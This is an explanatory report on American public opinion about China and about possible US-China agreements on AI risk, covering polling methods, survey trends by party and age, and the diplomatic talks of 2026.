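# American public opinion on China and on AI agreements with Beijing

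## What an AI agreement with Beijing could be, and how opinion on it is measured

The United States and China are the two leading developers of artificial intelligence, and their governments have begun official talks on its dangers, including AI systems that escape human control and AI that makes military decisions. Whether those talks can lead to an agreement depends partly on American voters, whose views seem to conflict. Most dislike China's government, but most also want AI slowed, regulated or kept under human control, which is hard to arrange while China keeps developing it. Much of the evidence on how voters would react to an agreement comes from surveys, and the rest comes from experiments, the history of arms control with the Soviet Union and recent elections.

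Here, "AI agreement" means any commitment between governments on AI risk, from regular talks to a binding treaty, so two people who both favor "an agreement with China" may have quite different things in mind.

### The forms an agreement could take

| Form | What the two governments would commit to | Vote in Congress |
|---|---|---|
| Official talks | Meeting and exchanging views | None |
| Joint statement | A political promise without legal force | None |
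| Shared safety standards | Testing AI models the same way, or reporting the same kinds of failure | None if companies follow them voluntarily; probably a new law if they are to bind companies |
| Executive agreement | A legally binding promise that the president makes without the Senate's two-thirds vote | None where the president already has the power; otherwise a majority in both houses |
| Treaty | A legally binding promise that the Senate must approve | Two-thirds of the senators present |
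| Mutual slowdown or ban | Limits on how fast or how far AI developers may go | Almost certainly, whether on a treaty, a law or both |

If all 100 senators are present, the two-thirds needed to approve a treaty is 67 votes. Neither party holds that many seats, so a treaty with Beijing would need a good number of senators from both. The House doesn't vote on treaties, but it votes on the money and laws that put them into effect. American courts often will not enforce a treaty until Congress has passed such a law.

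Executive agreements bind the country under international law much as treaties do. A president can make one alone if the Constitution or an existing statute gives him the authority. If neither does, Congress can grant it by simple majorities. Under the Arms Control and Disarmament Act of 1961, however, the president may not oblige the United States to limit its forces or armaments in a militarily significant way except through a treaty or a further act of Congress. Whether an AI model counts as an armament is an open question. That question would arise for a binding cap on military AI, but not for a joint statement, which has no legal force.

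Unlike the other rows in the table, a slowdown or ban describes what the countries would do, and it could be either a treaty or an executive agreement. It gets its own row because private companies do most of the relevant work in the United States, and no statute clearly lets a president order them to stop training larger models. It also depends most on verification, which is how each side checks that the other is keeping the agreement. A cap on training, unlike talks, requires some way of knowing what is running in the other country's data centers.

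### What Washington and Beijing have agreed so far

President Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, the first trip there by an American president since 2017, according to *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China*, a commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Chinese president, Xi Jinping, proposed "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability", a phrase both governments have since adopted. They discussed AI, though there is little evidence of what they said. Seth (2026), in *More Americans think China is world leader in AI, new survey reveals*, quotes Trump saying in July that "we talked about it when I was over in Beijing" and that they would do so again in September.

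Their officials had discussed AI slightly earlier. On September 24, China's Commerce Ministry announced that the two sides had held a first dialogue on AI during their latest round of trade talks, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It was the first such dialogue within the trade talks, but diplomats from the two countries had already met on AI in Geneva in May 2024.

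Trump and Xi held a summit in Washington on September 24, during Xi's state visit of September 23 to 25. Each government then published a list of results. The American list is a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and its wording on AI appears in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese list is *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua. On AI, the two texts match almost word for word. The countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", scheduled the next exchange for November, and agreed to create a communication channel for AI incidents.

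The American text calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the word "artificial", which he thinks makes intelligence sound "fake". The Chinese text calls them an "AI Dialogue", although the White House announced that the two leaders had agreed on the new term. AI is the seventh of the Chinese text's eight items. Neither text's passage on AI limits what a country may build or provides for any inspection. CBS News judged in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but noted analysts' view that the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

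The United States and China went further in November, at least by the American account. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in a speech on November 10 that the coming exchange in Shenzhen would involve sharing testing methods and setting up a direct alert channel for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met there for an hour on November 19. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Bessent told CNBC the next day that the two had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden had made a narrower pledge to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

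It is unclear how much wider the new pledge is. Bessent referred in a single sentence to both "any military decisions" and "major military actions", which are very different commitments. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi urged both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep it under human control, but it mentions no military agreement. Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that, nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work.

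The dealings to date fall in the top two rows of the table, though shared testing methods could be a step into the third. None has needed a vote in Congress. The two countries remain rivals. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to further restrict China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centers abroad. Bessent maintained that the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition." The leaders expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting of the year (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

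### The slowdown debate of September 2026

While the diplomats prepared for Xi's visit, leaders of companies that build the most advanced AI models called for slower development so that government regulation could catch up. Trump resisted because he said China would gain an advantage. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026), an Associated Press report, describes both positions.

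Trump's objection rests on a view he expressed in July, when he said of the AI race that "whoever wins that race is probably going to win. Period." If he is right, and if China would not slow down too, an American slowdown would give China an advantage that the United States may never win back. Bessent makes a more defensive argument that the lead of American laboratories is the best protection against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use against computer networks.

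Both versions of the argument are strongest against a slowdown that America undertakes alone. A mutual slowdown would answer them, at least in principle, if Beijing kept its word and Washington could verify it. Verification therefore matters to people worried about AI as much as to people worried about China. Some voters reject the premise altogether. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the AP she could not see why a rival's progress should stop Americans from being "more humane" about the technology.

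The debate shows why wording matters in polls. Someone can say yes when asked whether AI is moving too fast, with no mention of China, and then hesitate when the next question adds that China might catch up. The second is a trade-off question, meaning it attaches a drawback to an option. Trade-off questions often get different results from questions that mention no drawback.

### How to read a poll

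A probability panel is a survey group that the pollster recruits by random selection, for instance from a list of home addresses, so that nearly everyone has a known chance of being chosen. An opt-in panel consists of volunteers, often people who answer online surveys for small rewards. Pollsters weight the volunteers' answers, counting some people more than others so that the group resembles the population in traits such as age and education. Weighting cannot correct for differences that nobody measured. If people who sign up for online surveys are more comfortable with technology than others of the same age and education, an opt-in poll on AI will have that bias no matter how many people it surveys.

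Polls also differ in whom they survey. Some sample all adults, including people who cannot vote or never do. Others sample only registered voters, or only likely voters, whom the pollster expects to vote. This choice can change results on AI. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, by the AP and the research organization NORC, people under 30 were more worried about the speed of AI than people over 60. Younger Americans vote less, so a sample of likely voters would probably be somewhat less worried than a sample of all adults.

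The margin of error measures how far chance alone might have pushed a result. For a share *p* in a simple random sample of *n* people, at the usual 95% level of confidence, it is

margin = 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Suppose 50% of 1,000 people polled favor a treaty. Then *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25, dividing by 1,000 gives 0.00025, the square root of that is about 0.0158, and multiplying by 1.96 gives 0.031, or a margin of 3.1 points. The poll is therefore consistent with true support from about 47% to 53%. Comparisons have larger margins than single figures. The margin on the change in support between two such polls a year apart is about 4.4 points. If one poll shows 52% for the treaty and 48% against, the margin on that four-point gap is about 6 points, so the treaty's lead could be due to who happened to be polled.

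The margin of error is larger for smaller groups. If 300 of the 1,000 respondents are Republicans and 61% of those support the Make America Great Again (MAGA) movement, the sample includes 183 MAGA Republicans, and the margin for that group is above 7 points. The 61% figure is from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' 2026 survey, as reported in *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026).

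Real polls have larger margins of error than the formula gives. The AP-NORC poll interviewed 2,140 adults from a probability panel on September 24–28, 2026, starting on the day of the Washington summit. The formula gives 2.1 points for a sample of that size, but the pollsters report 2.9, mainly because weighting reduces precision. Their 2,140 interviews carry about as much information as 1,140 from a simple random draw. Even with the larger margin, the 64% of Americans they found who think AI is developing too fast are a clear majority. The margin covers only chance error. A loaded question biases the answers whatever the sample size, and for an opt-in panel the margin itself depends on assuming that the weighting worked.

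The answer options also affect the results. A forced choice between two positions shows which way people lean but hides how many had no view until someone asked. Offering "not sure" lets undecided people say so, but leaves their leanings unknown. When the Pew Research Center asked which country was ahead in AI, 36% of Americans chose China, 12% the United States and 18% neither, while 33% were unsure, as Seth reports. Excluding those who were unsure raises China's share to about 55%. The same survey could therefore be reported as showing that about a third of Americans think China is ahead, or that most Americans with an opinion do. Results on AI treaties, which few people have thought about, can also be reported either way.

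The last thing to check is who paid for the poll. An advocacy poll is commissioned by a group that campaigns on the issue, and that group can choose the wording and decide which results to publish. Its numbers may still be sound, but the exact question is worth reading before the percentage. A similar result from a pollster with no stake in the issue is stronger evidence.

### Feelings, policy preferences and voting priorities

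Surveys about China measure several things that commentators often confuse, including feelings and policy preferences. A feeling is how warm or cold someone is toward the country. Pollsters measure it as favorability, the share of people with a favorable opinion, or on a feeling thermometer from 0 (very negative) to 100 (very positive). A policy preference is what someone wants the government to do. Kafura reports that in the Chicago Council's July 2026 survey, Americans gave China an average of 39 on the thermometer, yet 57% wanted friendly cooperation and engagement with it, while 40% preferred to limit the growth of its power. People can dislike a government and still want to deal with it, sometimes because they dislike it and want to know what it is doing.

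Pollsters use "salience" to mean how much an issue matters to voters when they choose a candidate. Other measures are easy to confuse with it. About 8 in 10 adults told AP-NORC that it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers, and respondents could call as many goals important as they liked. Asking people to name the one issue that will decide their vote is a better measure of salience. A senator weighing a treaty with Beijing has most to fear from voters who oppose it strongly enough to change their vote, and a favorability rating doesn't measure how many there are.

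## Trend surveys: how Americans feel about China

Americans feel warmer toward China than they did three years ago, although most still dislike it. The Pew Research Center, the polling company Gallup and the Chicago Council on Global Affairs have each asked about this for decades. Their questions and percentages differ, but all three recorded a low in 2023 or 2024 and have recorded higher ratings every year since.

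### The three series

Pew asks people whether their opinion of China is very favorable, somewhat favorable, somewhat unfavorable or very unfavorable. Silver and Clancy (2026) reported in *Americans’ views of China have grown somewhat more positive in recent years* that 27% of adults were favorable and 71% unfavorable in a survey of 3,507 members of Pew's online probability panel on March 23–29, 2026. At the low point in 2023, the figures were 14% and 83%. Dislike has also become milder, with the share choosing "very unfavorable" falling from 44% to 29% over those three years, according to Pew Research Center's *Topline questionnaire Spring 2026 Global Attitudes Survey* (2026).

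Gallup has asked a similar question since 1979. In its poll of February 2–16, 2026, 34% of Americans had a favorable view of China, more than double the record low of 15% in 2023, according to Gallup's *Americans' Views of Canada, Great Britain Drop to New Lows* (2026). Gallup's samples are smaller than Pew's; its 2024 poll surveyed roughly 1,000 adults by telephone, according to the South China Morning Post's *About 40% of Americans see China as top US enemy*.

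The Chicago Council on Global Affairs has used a feeling thermometer to measure American views of China since 1978. Its *American Views of China Hit All-Time Low* (2024) reported an average rating of 26 in 2024, the lowest since the ratings began. The average rose to 35 in October 2025, in a poll of 1,016 adults, and to 39 in July 2026. The Council's *Americans Reverse Course on US-China Competition* (2025) gives the August 2024 average as 24 rather than 26, possibly because the Council ran three polls that month, each with just over 1,000 respondents. On either figure, the average has since risen by at least 13 degrees.

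The table combines these reports with Gallup's full record of its China ratings.

| Year | Pew, favorable | Gallup, favorable | Chicago Council, average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 43% (phone) | 50% | |
| 2018 | 38% (phone) | 53% | |
| 2019 | 26% (phone) | 41% | |
| 2020 | 27% (phone), 19% (online) | 33% | |
| 2021 | 21% | 20% | |
| 2022 | 16% | 20% | 32 |
| 2023 | 14% | 15% | |
| 2024 | 16% | 20% | 26 |
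| 2025 | 21% | 29% | 35 |
| 2026 | 27% | 34% | 39 |

Pew also asked 1,168 adults to rate China on a feeling thermometer on September 14–20, just before the Washington summit (Clancy, 2026, *Americans’ views of China have warmed in recent years*). Their average rating was 37 degrees, up from 28 in 2021 but below the 42 of 2018, according to *皮尤调查：美国民众对华观感回暖，年轻人更正面* (2026), a report by the Shanghai news site 观察者网 (Guancha). The Pew and Chicago Council averages for 2026 are two degrees apart.

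The thermometer also shows how many people have no strong feeling either way. In September, 54% of respondents gave China a cold rating, 19% a warm one and 27% a neutral one. Pew's favorability question has no neutral option, and in March 71% chose "unfavorable". If opinion changed little between March and September, roughly two-thirds of the neutral group would pick "unfavorable" when they have to choose. So the seven in ten Americans who view China unfavorably include many who are close to indifferent.

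### Why Pew and Gallup differ

Gallup's favorable share in 2026 was seven points higher than Pew's, although the two polls were only about six weeks apart. Much of the gap probably comes from how people answer, which is by phone for Gallup and online for Pew. Pew ran the same questionnaire both ways in spring 2020, before moving the American part of its annual international survey online, and describes the test in *Examining how survey mode affects Americans’ views of international affairs* (Pew Research Center, 2021). Of those it phoned, 27% had a favorable opinion of China, compared with 19% of those who answered online.

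The share of people who chose "very unfavorable" was similar by phone (33%) and online (35%). More people chose "somewhat unfavorable" online (44%) than by phone (33%), and fewer people online declined to answer. A common explanation for such patterns is that people with a mild dislike tend to soften it or keep it to themselves when talking to an interviewer.

The method can't fully explain the gap between the two pollsters, though, because the gap keeps changing. They were within a point of each other in 2021 and 2023 but eight points apart in 2025. Chance accounts for some of that change, since a sample of 1,000 has a margin of error of at least three points. Wording may also matter. Gallup's milder negative option, "mostly unfavorable", is a little stronger than Pew's "somewhat unfavorable", so people with slight doubts might be less willing to choose it. Nobody seems to have tested how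 much difference that makes.

Gallup's and Pew's results can also differ because of timing, since opinion sometimes changes quickly. Gallup's 2020 poll ended on February 16, before COVID-19 had spread widely in the United States, and found that 33% of Americans viewed China favorably. Pew's phone poll a few weeks later found 27%.

Most of these differences affect the level more than the trend. If phone interviews always make people sound a few points friendlier, they do so in both 2023 and 2026, so the change between those years is still about right. This only works within one series that keeps the same method. Pew's figure fell 24 points, from 38% by phone in 2018 to 14% online in 2023, but perhaps eight of those points come from the change of method. Gallup, which polled by phone in both years, also found a steep fall, but of 38 points.

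### Enemy, competitor or greatest enemy

Pew asked 8,512 adults on January 20–26, 2026 whether China was a partner, a competitor or an enemy of the United States. Silver and Clancy report that 60% called it a competitor, 28% an enemy and about 10% a partner. In 2024, 42% had called it an enemy. Comparing the 28% with the 71% who viewed China unfavorably in March suggests that at least four in ten adults dislike China without considering it an enemy.

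When a survey offers "competitor" as an answer, it attracts many people who would otherwise have to choose something harsher or decline to choose. Napolitan News Service (2026) published a poll of 1,000 registered voters, conducted by RMG Research on May 11–12, that asked whether China was an ally or an enemy. "Competitor" was not an option, and 47% said enemy while 11% said ally. Registered voters are also older than adults overall, which would raise the enemy figure a little.

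Gallup's question is more demanding because it asks people to name one country as America's greatest enemy without giving them a list. China's share was 11% in 2018 and 22% in early 2020, then doubled to 45% in 2021 and peaked at 50% in 2023. Gallup's latest reading, from February 2024, is 41%, so the series misses most of the recovery in views of China. That year, 67% of Republicans, 40% of independents and 18% of Democrats named China, and Democrats were more likely to name Russia than China, according to Gallup's *Americans Still See China as Nation's Top Foe, Russia Second* (2024).

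Each person names only one country, so China's share can fall just because another country alarms people more. Mentions of Iran rose from 2% to 9% between 2023 and 2024, during the war in Gaza and attacks on shipping by the Iranian-backed Houthis. Gallup reported that the most dramatic change in the series involved North Korea, which 51% of Americans named in 2018 and 14% the next year, after Trump had worked to ease tensions with it. Answers to Pew's question may also depend on how China compares with other countries. The share calling China an enemy dropped from 35% in January 2022 to 25% in March, after Russia had invaded Ukraine.

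### The fall after 2017

The trade war is the most obvious explanation for the first part of the fall. Trump began imposing tariffs on Chinese goods in 2018, and between early 2018 and early 2019, before COVID-19 emerged, China's favorability fell by 12 points in both Pew's phone polls and Gallup's. Pew found a drop of 17 points among Republicans and 10 among Democrats. Axios' *Americans grow a bit friendlier toward China* (2026) likewise dates the bipartisan distrust of China to Trump's first term. The timing fits, but tariffs were only one part of a wider quarrel over technology, spying and trade, and the polls don't show which part people were reacting to.

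The pandemic's effect on American opinion of China is clearest in the strength of dislike. In Pew's phone polls, the share of Americans with a "very unfavorable" opinion rose from 23% in spring 2019 to 33% in spring 2020 and 42% that summer. In Gallup's, the favorable share fell from 33% in February 2020 to 20% in February 2021. Pew Research Center (2026), drawing on interviews with more than 45,000 people in 37 countries, reports that views of China were near historic lows in many countries at the start of the decade. This also supports the pandemic explanation, because a trade war between Washington and Beijing would not explain low opinions in many other countries very well.

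The pandemic is a weaker explanation for why the low in Pew's and Gallup's polls came as late as 2023. Americans had newer grievances by then. Gallup conducted its poll in the month the US military shot down a Chinese surveillance balloon, and Gallup also cited concern about China's alleged support for Russia's war in Ukraine.

Gallup recorded an even faster drop in 1989. Early that year, 72% of Americans viewed China favorably. By August, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, the share had fallen to 34%. It did not reach 50% again until 2017.

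### The recovery since 2023

The recovery began before Trump returned to office, although several explanations of it depend on his return. The share of Americans with a favorable view of China in Gallup's polling rose from 15% to 20% by February 2024, almost entirely because independents moved from 18% to 29%. The overall share then rose to 29% in a poll that started two weeks after Trump's inauguration in January 2025. He had announced a new tariff on China by then, but the much larger tariffs of that spring, and most of their effects on prices, came later.

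One possible explanation is that Democrats are reacting against Trump. The Council's 2025 report suggests that they may have accepted competition with China under a Democratic president but become less comfortable with Trump's approach. In Pew's March 2026 survey, 11% of Democrats were confident that Trump could make good decisions about China policy, compared with 71% of Republicans. Favorable views of China have also risen most among Democrats, from 18% in 2023 to 34% in 2026 in Pew's polls, while among Republicans they rose from 10% to 18%.

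Democrats did not cool toward China once Trump began courting Xi, which suggests they were not only opposing whatever he did. Their average on the Chicago Council thermometer was 42 in October 2025 and 45 in July 2026, two months after Trump visited Beijing. The three-degree rise could be chance, but there is no sign of a fall.

Another possible explanation is that Republicans dislike China less because they follow Trump, who now wants better relations with Beijing. After a year of quarrels between Trump and Canada, for example, Republicans' favorable rating of Canada fell from 85% to 62% in Gallup's polls, while Democrats' hardly changed. The evidence for China is mixed. Republican favorability rose from 6% in 2023 to 23% in early 2025, well before Trump's visit to Beijing, then slipped to 18% in early 2026. On the Chicago Council thermometer, Republicans' rating of China rose from 20 in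 2024 to 31 in July 2026, and the visit could account for some of that rise. A reading taken just before he left would have made its effect clearer.

Tariffs may have changed minds more directly, by making people think that trade with China keeps prices down. In a March 2026 poll by the Chicago Council, the broadcaster NPR and the polling firm Ipsos, 76% of Americans said that tariffs on Chinese imports had been bad for the cost of living (Jin and Kafura, 2026, *Gen Z Isn’t Concerned About China*). This doesn't show that they like China better as a result. The generations also differed little, with 71% of Baby Boomers and 78% of the youngest adults giving that answer, so tariffs don't seem to explain why the young feel so much warmer toward China.

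Social media is the usual explanation for young Americans' warmer views of China. In early 2025, when a TikTok ban seemed close, hundreds of thousands of Americans joined the Chinese app Xiaohongshu, or RedNote, and millions watched the YouTuber IShowSpeed livestream his trip to China. The Diplomat's *Digital Media May Be Easing China-US Tensions, Not Fueling Them* (2025) describes research finding that Americans who get their news mainly online and from social media are less hostile to China. A report carried by KTVZ, an Oregon television station, connects the newer poll numbers to online trends such as "Chinamaxxing", in which users take up Chinese habits.

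Any effect of social media on views of China is hard to isolate, because people who get their news there tend to be young, and people who already like China may be more inclined to watch videos about it. 观察者网 reports that average ratings of China on Pew's thermometer rose between 2021 and 2026 among both adults under 50 and those 50 and over. Livestreams are therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the national change, whatever their effect on the young. Pew also found that positive views of China had become more widespread in other countries, which counts against any explanation that relies entirely on American politics.

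### Party and age

| Measure, 2026 | Democrats | Independents | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable, Gallup, February | 42% | 38% | 18% |
| Favorable, Pew, March | 34% | | 18% |
| Average rating, Chicago Council, July | 45 | 42 | 31 |
| Average rating, Pew, September | 43 | | 29 |
| "Enemy", Pew, January | 14% | | 44% |

Pew counts independents who lean toward a party with that party, so it has no separate figures for them. The parties used to be closer. In 2018 Pew found that 40% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans viewed China favorably, and in 2006 the parties were only a point apart. The gap has grown as opinion of China has recovered, because Democrats have warmed faster. Republicans have still softened considerably since the worst years. The share giving China a zero on Pew's thermometer fell from 37% in 2021 to 19% in September 2026.

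The age gap is about as wide. Pew Research Center's *Views of China by age* (2026) reports that 38% of Americans aged 18 to 34 view China favorably, compared with 28% of those aged 35 to 49 and 19% of those 50 and over. The gap exists within each party, so younger Americans' Democratic lean does not fully explain it. Among Republicans, 32% of those under 50 call China an enemy, compared with 55% of those 50 and over. Among Democrats, the figures are 10% and 18%. Brookings' *How do Americans view China?* also covers partisan and generational divides. It discusses a survey report that Brookings and the Chicago Council published in December 2026.

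### Whether the age gap will last

In Chicago Council surveys, younger Americans are less likely than older ones to see China as a threat. Jin and Kafura report that in the Council's July 2025 survey of 2,148 people, 34% of Gen Z adults (those born from 1997 on) considered China's development as a world power a critical threat, compared with 43% of Millennials, 56% of Generation X and 62% of Baby Boomers. In the March 2026 poll, a quarter of Gen Z said China was no threat at all, compared with 4% of Boomers. Still, more of Gen Z called China a rival or an adversary (43%) than an ally or partner (28%), and 27% didn't know how to describe the relationship.

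Those March figures are imprecise. The poll had 1,025 respondents, and about a fifth of American adults are Gen Z, then at most 29 years old, so the Gen Z results rest on about 200 people and have a margin of error of about seven points. The gap between Gen Z and Boomers is far larger than that, but the gap with Millennials often isn't.

Jin and Kafura suggest that as younger generations make up more of the electorate, the gap between public attitudes and Washington's approach to China may widen. This assumes that Gen Z will keep its views. There are at least three reasons why the young might be warmer toward China in 2026:

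- They grew up at a different time and will carry their outlook through life (a generational effect).
- People tend to be less worried about foreign rivals when they are young, and grow more worried with age (an age effect).
- Recent events, such as the tariffs or the RedNote episode, moved everyone, but moved the young more, and later events could move them back (a period effect).

A single survey can't separate the effects of age and generation, because everyone in it who is 25 was also born in about the same year. Surveys repeated over many years can help, because they track each generation as it ages and allow comparisons with other generations at the same age. If Gen Z Americans are still much less worried about China in their forties than Millennials are now, that would be good evidence of a generational change. If they become as worried as today's forty-year-olds, the difference was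 mostly due to age.

So far, the evidence for a lasting change is weak. In January 2020, 33% of Millennials, then mostly between 24 and 39, saw China's rise as a critical threat. In 2025, 34% of Gen Z did, so today's young adults are about as worried as young adults were before the pandemic. The Millennial share then rose to 48% in 2023 and has fallen only part of the way back. Gen Z may also become more worried in the next crisis. Pew's thermometer ratings are consistent with this. The gap between adults under 50 and those 50 and over has stayed at about 10 degrees for a decade, 观察者网 reports, and an unusually friendly new generation should have widened it at least a little.

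In the Council's surveys, Gen Z has not always been less concerned about China than older generations. In 2020, 50% of Gen Z adults saw China as a threat, compared with 42% of Boomers in January of that year. The Gen Z sample must have been very small, however, because only the generation's oldest members were adults then. Gen Z's figure fell to 34% in 2025, but most of the Gen Z adults in that survey had been too young to take part in 2020, so the two figures largely describe different people.

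Generational replacement can explain only a small part of the recent warming toward China. Adults under 50 rated China 42 on Pew's thermometer in September and older adults rated it 31, and the average ages of the two groups are roughly 30 years apart. If the whole 11-degree difference is generational, each later year of birth adds a little under 0.4 degrees. Five years of older people dying and younger ones reaching adulthood would then raise the national average by less than 2 degrees, but it rose by 9 between 2021 and 2026. Most of that rise must have come from people changing their minds, so it could reverse.

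Age alone also doesn't fully explain why younger Americans view China more favorably than older Americans do. In South Korea the pattern is reversed, with 21% of adults under 35 viewing China favorably, compared with 35% of those 50 and over.

### The country, its people and its leader

All these questions refer to "China" without defining it. One respondent may think of the Communist Party, another of the Chinese navy, and a third of a neighbor, a phone or a video of Chongqing. None of the three series measures views of the Chinese people separately from views of their government. A rise in favorability could therefore mean that Americans think better of Beijing's conduct, or only that more of them enjoy Chinese apps.

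Pew asks separately about Xi Jinping, and Americans rate him lower than China. In March 2026, 17% of Americans had at least some confidence in him to do the right thing in world affairs, 71% had little or none, and 11% had never heard of him. The 17% is about double the 8% of 2023. In 2022 it was 16%, but Pew's online question did not yet let people say that they had never heard of him. When Pew added that option in 2023, 13% chose it, which probably explains some of the apparent halving that year.

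The gap between favorable opinion of China and confidence in Xi is widest among young Americans. According to Pew Research Center, 38% of Americans aged 18 to 34 have a favorable opinion of China, but only 21% have confidence in Xi. Among those 50 and over, the figures are 19% and 14%. Younger Americans' warmer views of China extend only partly to Xi, who would sign an AI agreement. Confidence in him is closer to what such an agreement would require than a favorable opinion of China is, but Pew's question doesn't measure whether Americans expect him to keep his word.

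## Policy surveys: what Americans want done about China

Most Americans still dislike China, but since 2024 the balance of opinion on policy has moved from limiting its power to cooperating with it.

### Friendly cooperation or limiting China's power

In the longest-running policy question, the Chicago Council has asked Americans since 2006 to choose between friendly cooperation and engagement with China and actively working to limit the growth of its power. In 2024, respondents favored limiting China's power by 55% to 40%. In 2025, they favored cooperation by 53% to 44%, the first majority for cooperation since 2019, and in July 2026 they favored it by 57% to 40%.

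| Share choosing cooperation | 2024 | 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 40% | 53% | 57% |
| Democrats | 47% | 66% | 64% (moderate or conservative), 72% (liberal) |
| Independents | 44% | 56% | |
| Republicans | 28% | 33% | 57% (non-MAGA only) |
| Gen Z | 38% | 59% | |
| Millennials | 42% | 58% | |
| Generation X | 40% | 48% | |
| Baby Boomers | 38% | 48% | |

Democrats and independents produced most of the change between 2024 and 2025. Republicans have moved since then but remain split. Kafura reports that 63% of MAGA Republicans want to limit China's power, while 57% of other Republicans want cooperation. About six in ten Republicans are MAGA supporters, so if nearly all the MAGA Republicans who did not choose limiting China's power chose cooperation, roughly 44% of the whole party now favors it, up from 33% in 2025. The margin of error for all Republicans was 4.2 points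 in the Council's 2024 survey. It is probably more than six points for the smaller non-MAGA group, so that group could be evenly split.

Trump has moved toward cooperation with China since his May visit to Beijing, but most MAGA Republicans have not, at least when the survey question doesn't mention him.

Jin and Kafura found that Gen Z and Boomers were equally likely to want cooperation in 2024, at 38%, despite the wide age gap in feelings toward China. In 2025, they found a gap of 11 points. Because it opened within a single year, this gap looks more like a reaction to events than a settled difference between generations.

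The forced choice also hides how many people want some of each policy. In 2024 the Chicago Council on Global Affairs offered a third answer, to cooperate when appropriate and limit China's growth when appropriate, and 55% of Americans chose it, including majorities of Democrats, independents and Republicans. Some of the 57% who chose cooperation in 2026 would presumably have chosen that answer if it had been offered.

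The Council takes no official position on China policy, but the funders of its 2025 survey included the Korea Foundation, which is affiliated with the South Korean government. Polls for other sponsors have found similar movement. *US perceptions of China are improving, poll finds* (Schor, 2025) describes a poll by the center-left think tank Third Way in which a majority wanted to cooperate and find "areas of agreement" with China, up from 32% in 2023. The alternative, "defending America's interests", was also appealingly worded, so the question did not favor cooperation. The Searchlight Institute, another think tank, and the polling firm Hart found 50% for cooperation and 40% for limiting China's power, according to *China hawks are losing the public opinion battle* (Responsible Statecraft, 2026). Responsible Statecraft belongs to the Quincy Institute, which argues for a less military foreign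 policy and better relations with Beijing.

The commercial pollster YouGov asked a milder question of 1,068 adult citizens from its opt-in panel on May 18–22, 2026, days after Trump's visit. It found that 35% wanted a closer relationship with China, while 15% wanted a more distant one, down from 33% three years earlier. The other half chose neither. Since only a minority wanted closer ties, the Council's 57% probably includes many who would be content with relations as they are.

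### Hawks who want a deal

American Compass, a conservative think tank, campaigns for a complete ban on selling advanced AI chips to China. It commissioned YouGov to survey 1,000 registered voters on May 1–5, 2026, shortly before the Beijing summit. For this poll, the American Compass AI and China Survey (2026), the think tank defined a "China hawk" as someone who meets three conditions:

- calls China a rival or an adversary, rather than an ally or a potential partner;
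- wants to prevent Chinese companies from investing in the United States;
- opposes exporting AI chips to China.

By this definition 39% of voters are hawks, and 12% take the opposite view on all three. The remaining half mix the two.

The survey then asked whether Trump should use his time in Beijing to seek a deal that would increase economic cooperation or take a hard line that would further separate the two economies. Voters preferred the deal by 66% to 12%. Hawks preferred it too, by 55% to 24%, with 21% unsure. The sample included about 390 hawks, so the margin of error for that group is around five points, far too small to explain the deal's 31-point lead.

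This evidence is useful partly because it goes against the position of its sponsor, American Compass, which wants the two economies to separate. American Compass concludes that people are unsure what the alternative to cooperation would be, and that decoupling would need a much clearer strategy and explanation. But hawks may already know what they want, which is to sell soybeans to China while keeping Chinese factories and engineers out of the United States.

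The wording may have raised support for the deal. "Deal" sounds better than "hard line", and the question put Trump in charge of the negotiation, which probably reassured some Republicans. The Council's question mentions neither Trump nor a deal, and MAGA Republicans reject cooperation on that question. American Compass reports the answers by hawk score but not by party, so its survey doesn't show how much Trump's name mattered. The "rival" part of the definition is fairly loose, since a person can call China a rival without much hostility, but the other two conditions are stricter because they require support for restrictions.

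### Technology as the exception

Support for economic cooperation does not extend to advanced technology. In the American Compass survey, 58% of voters wanted to ban all sales of AI chips to China, 33% would allow sales only of chips a year or two behind the best, and 9% would allow sales of the best ones. Support for the full ban was 67% among Republicans, 55% among independents and 50% among Democrats. Among Gen Z voters, 39% supported the full ban and 49% preferred to allow sales of the older chips, although the sample included only 122 Gen Z voters.

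The sponsor wants this ban, so the wording of the questions matters. Respondents first heard that the United States was far ahead of China in AI chips, then heard an argument for selling and one for prohibiting sales, and chose between them. They were then offered the compromise of selling older chips, with an argument for and against it. This is more balanced than many advocacy polls, and everyone had a chance to switch to the compromise. But respondents had been told that America was far ahead, and people who think China has already caught up might see less point in a ban.

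In a July 2025 Chicago Council survey, 68% of Americans favored prohibiting US companies from selling sensitive high-tech products to China, down from 79% in 2024. Support fell from 78% to 56% among Democrats but stayed at about 83% among Republicans. Jin and Kafura found Gen Z divided, with 49% for the prohibition and 46% against. The restriction is still popular, but support has weakened in the same groups that now want more cooperation with China.

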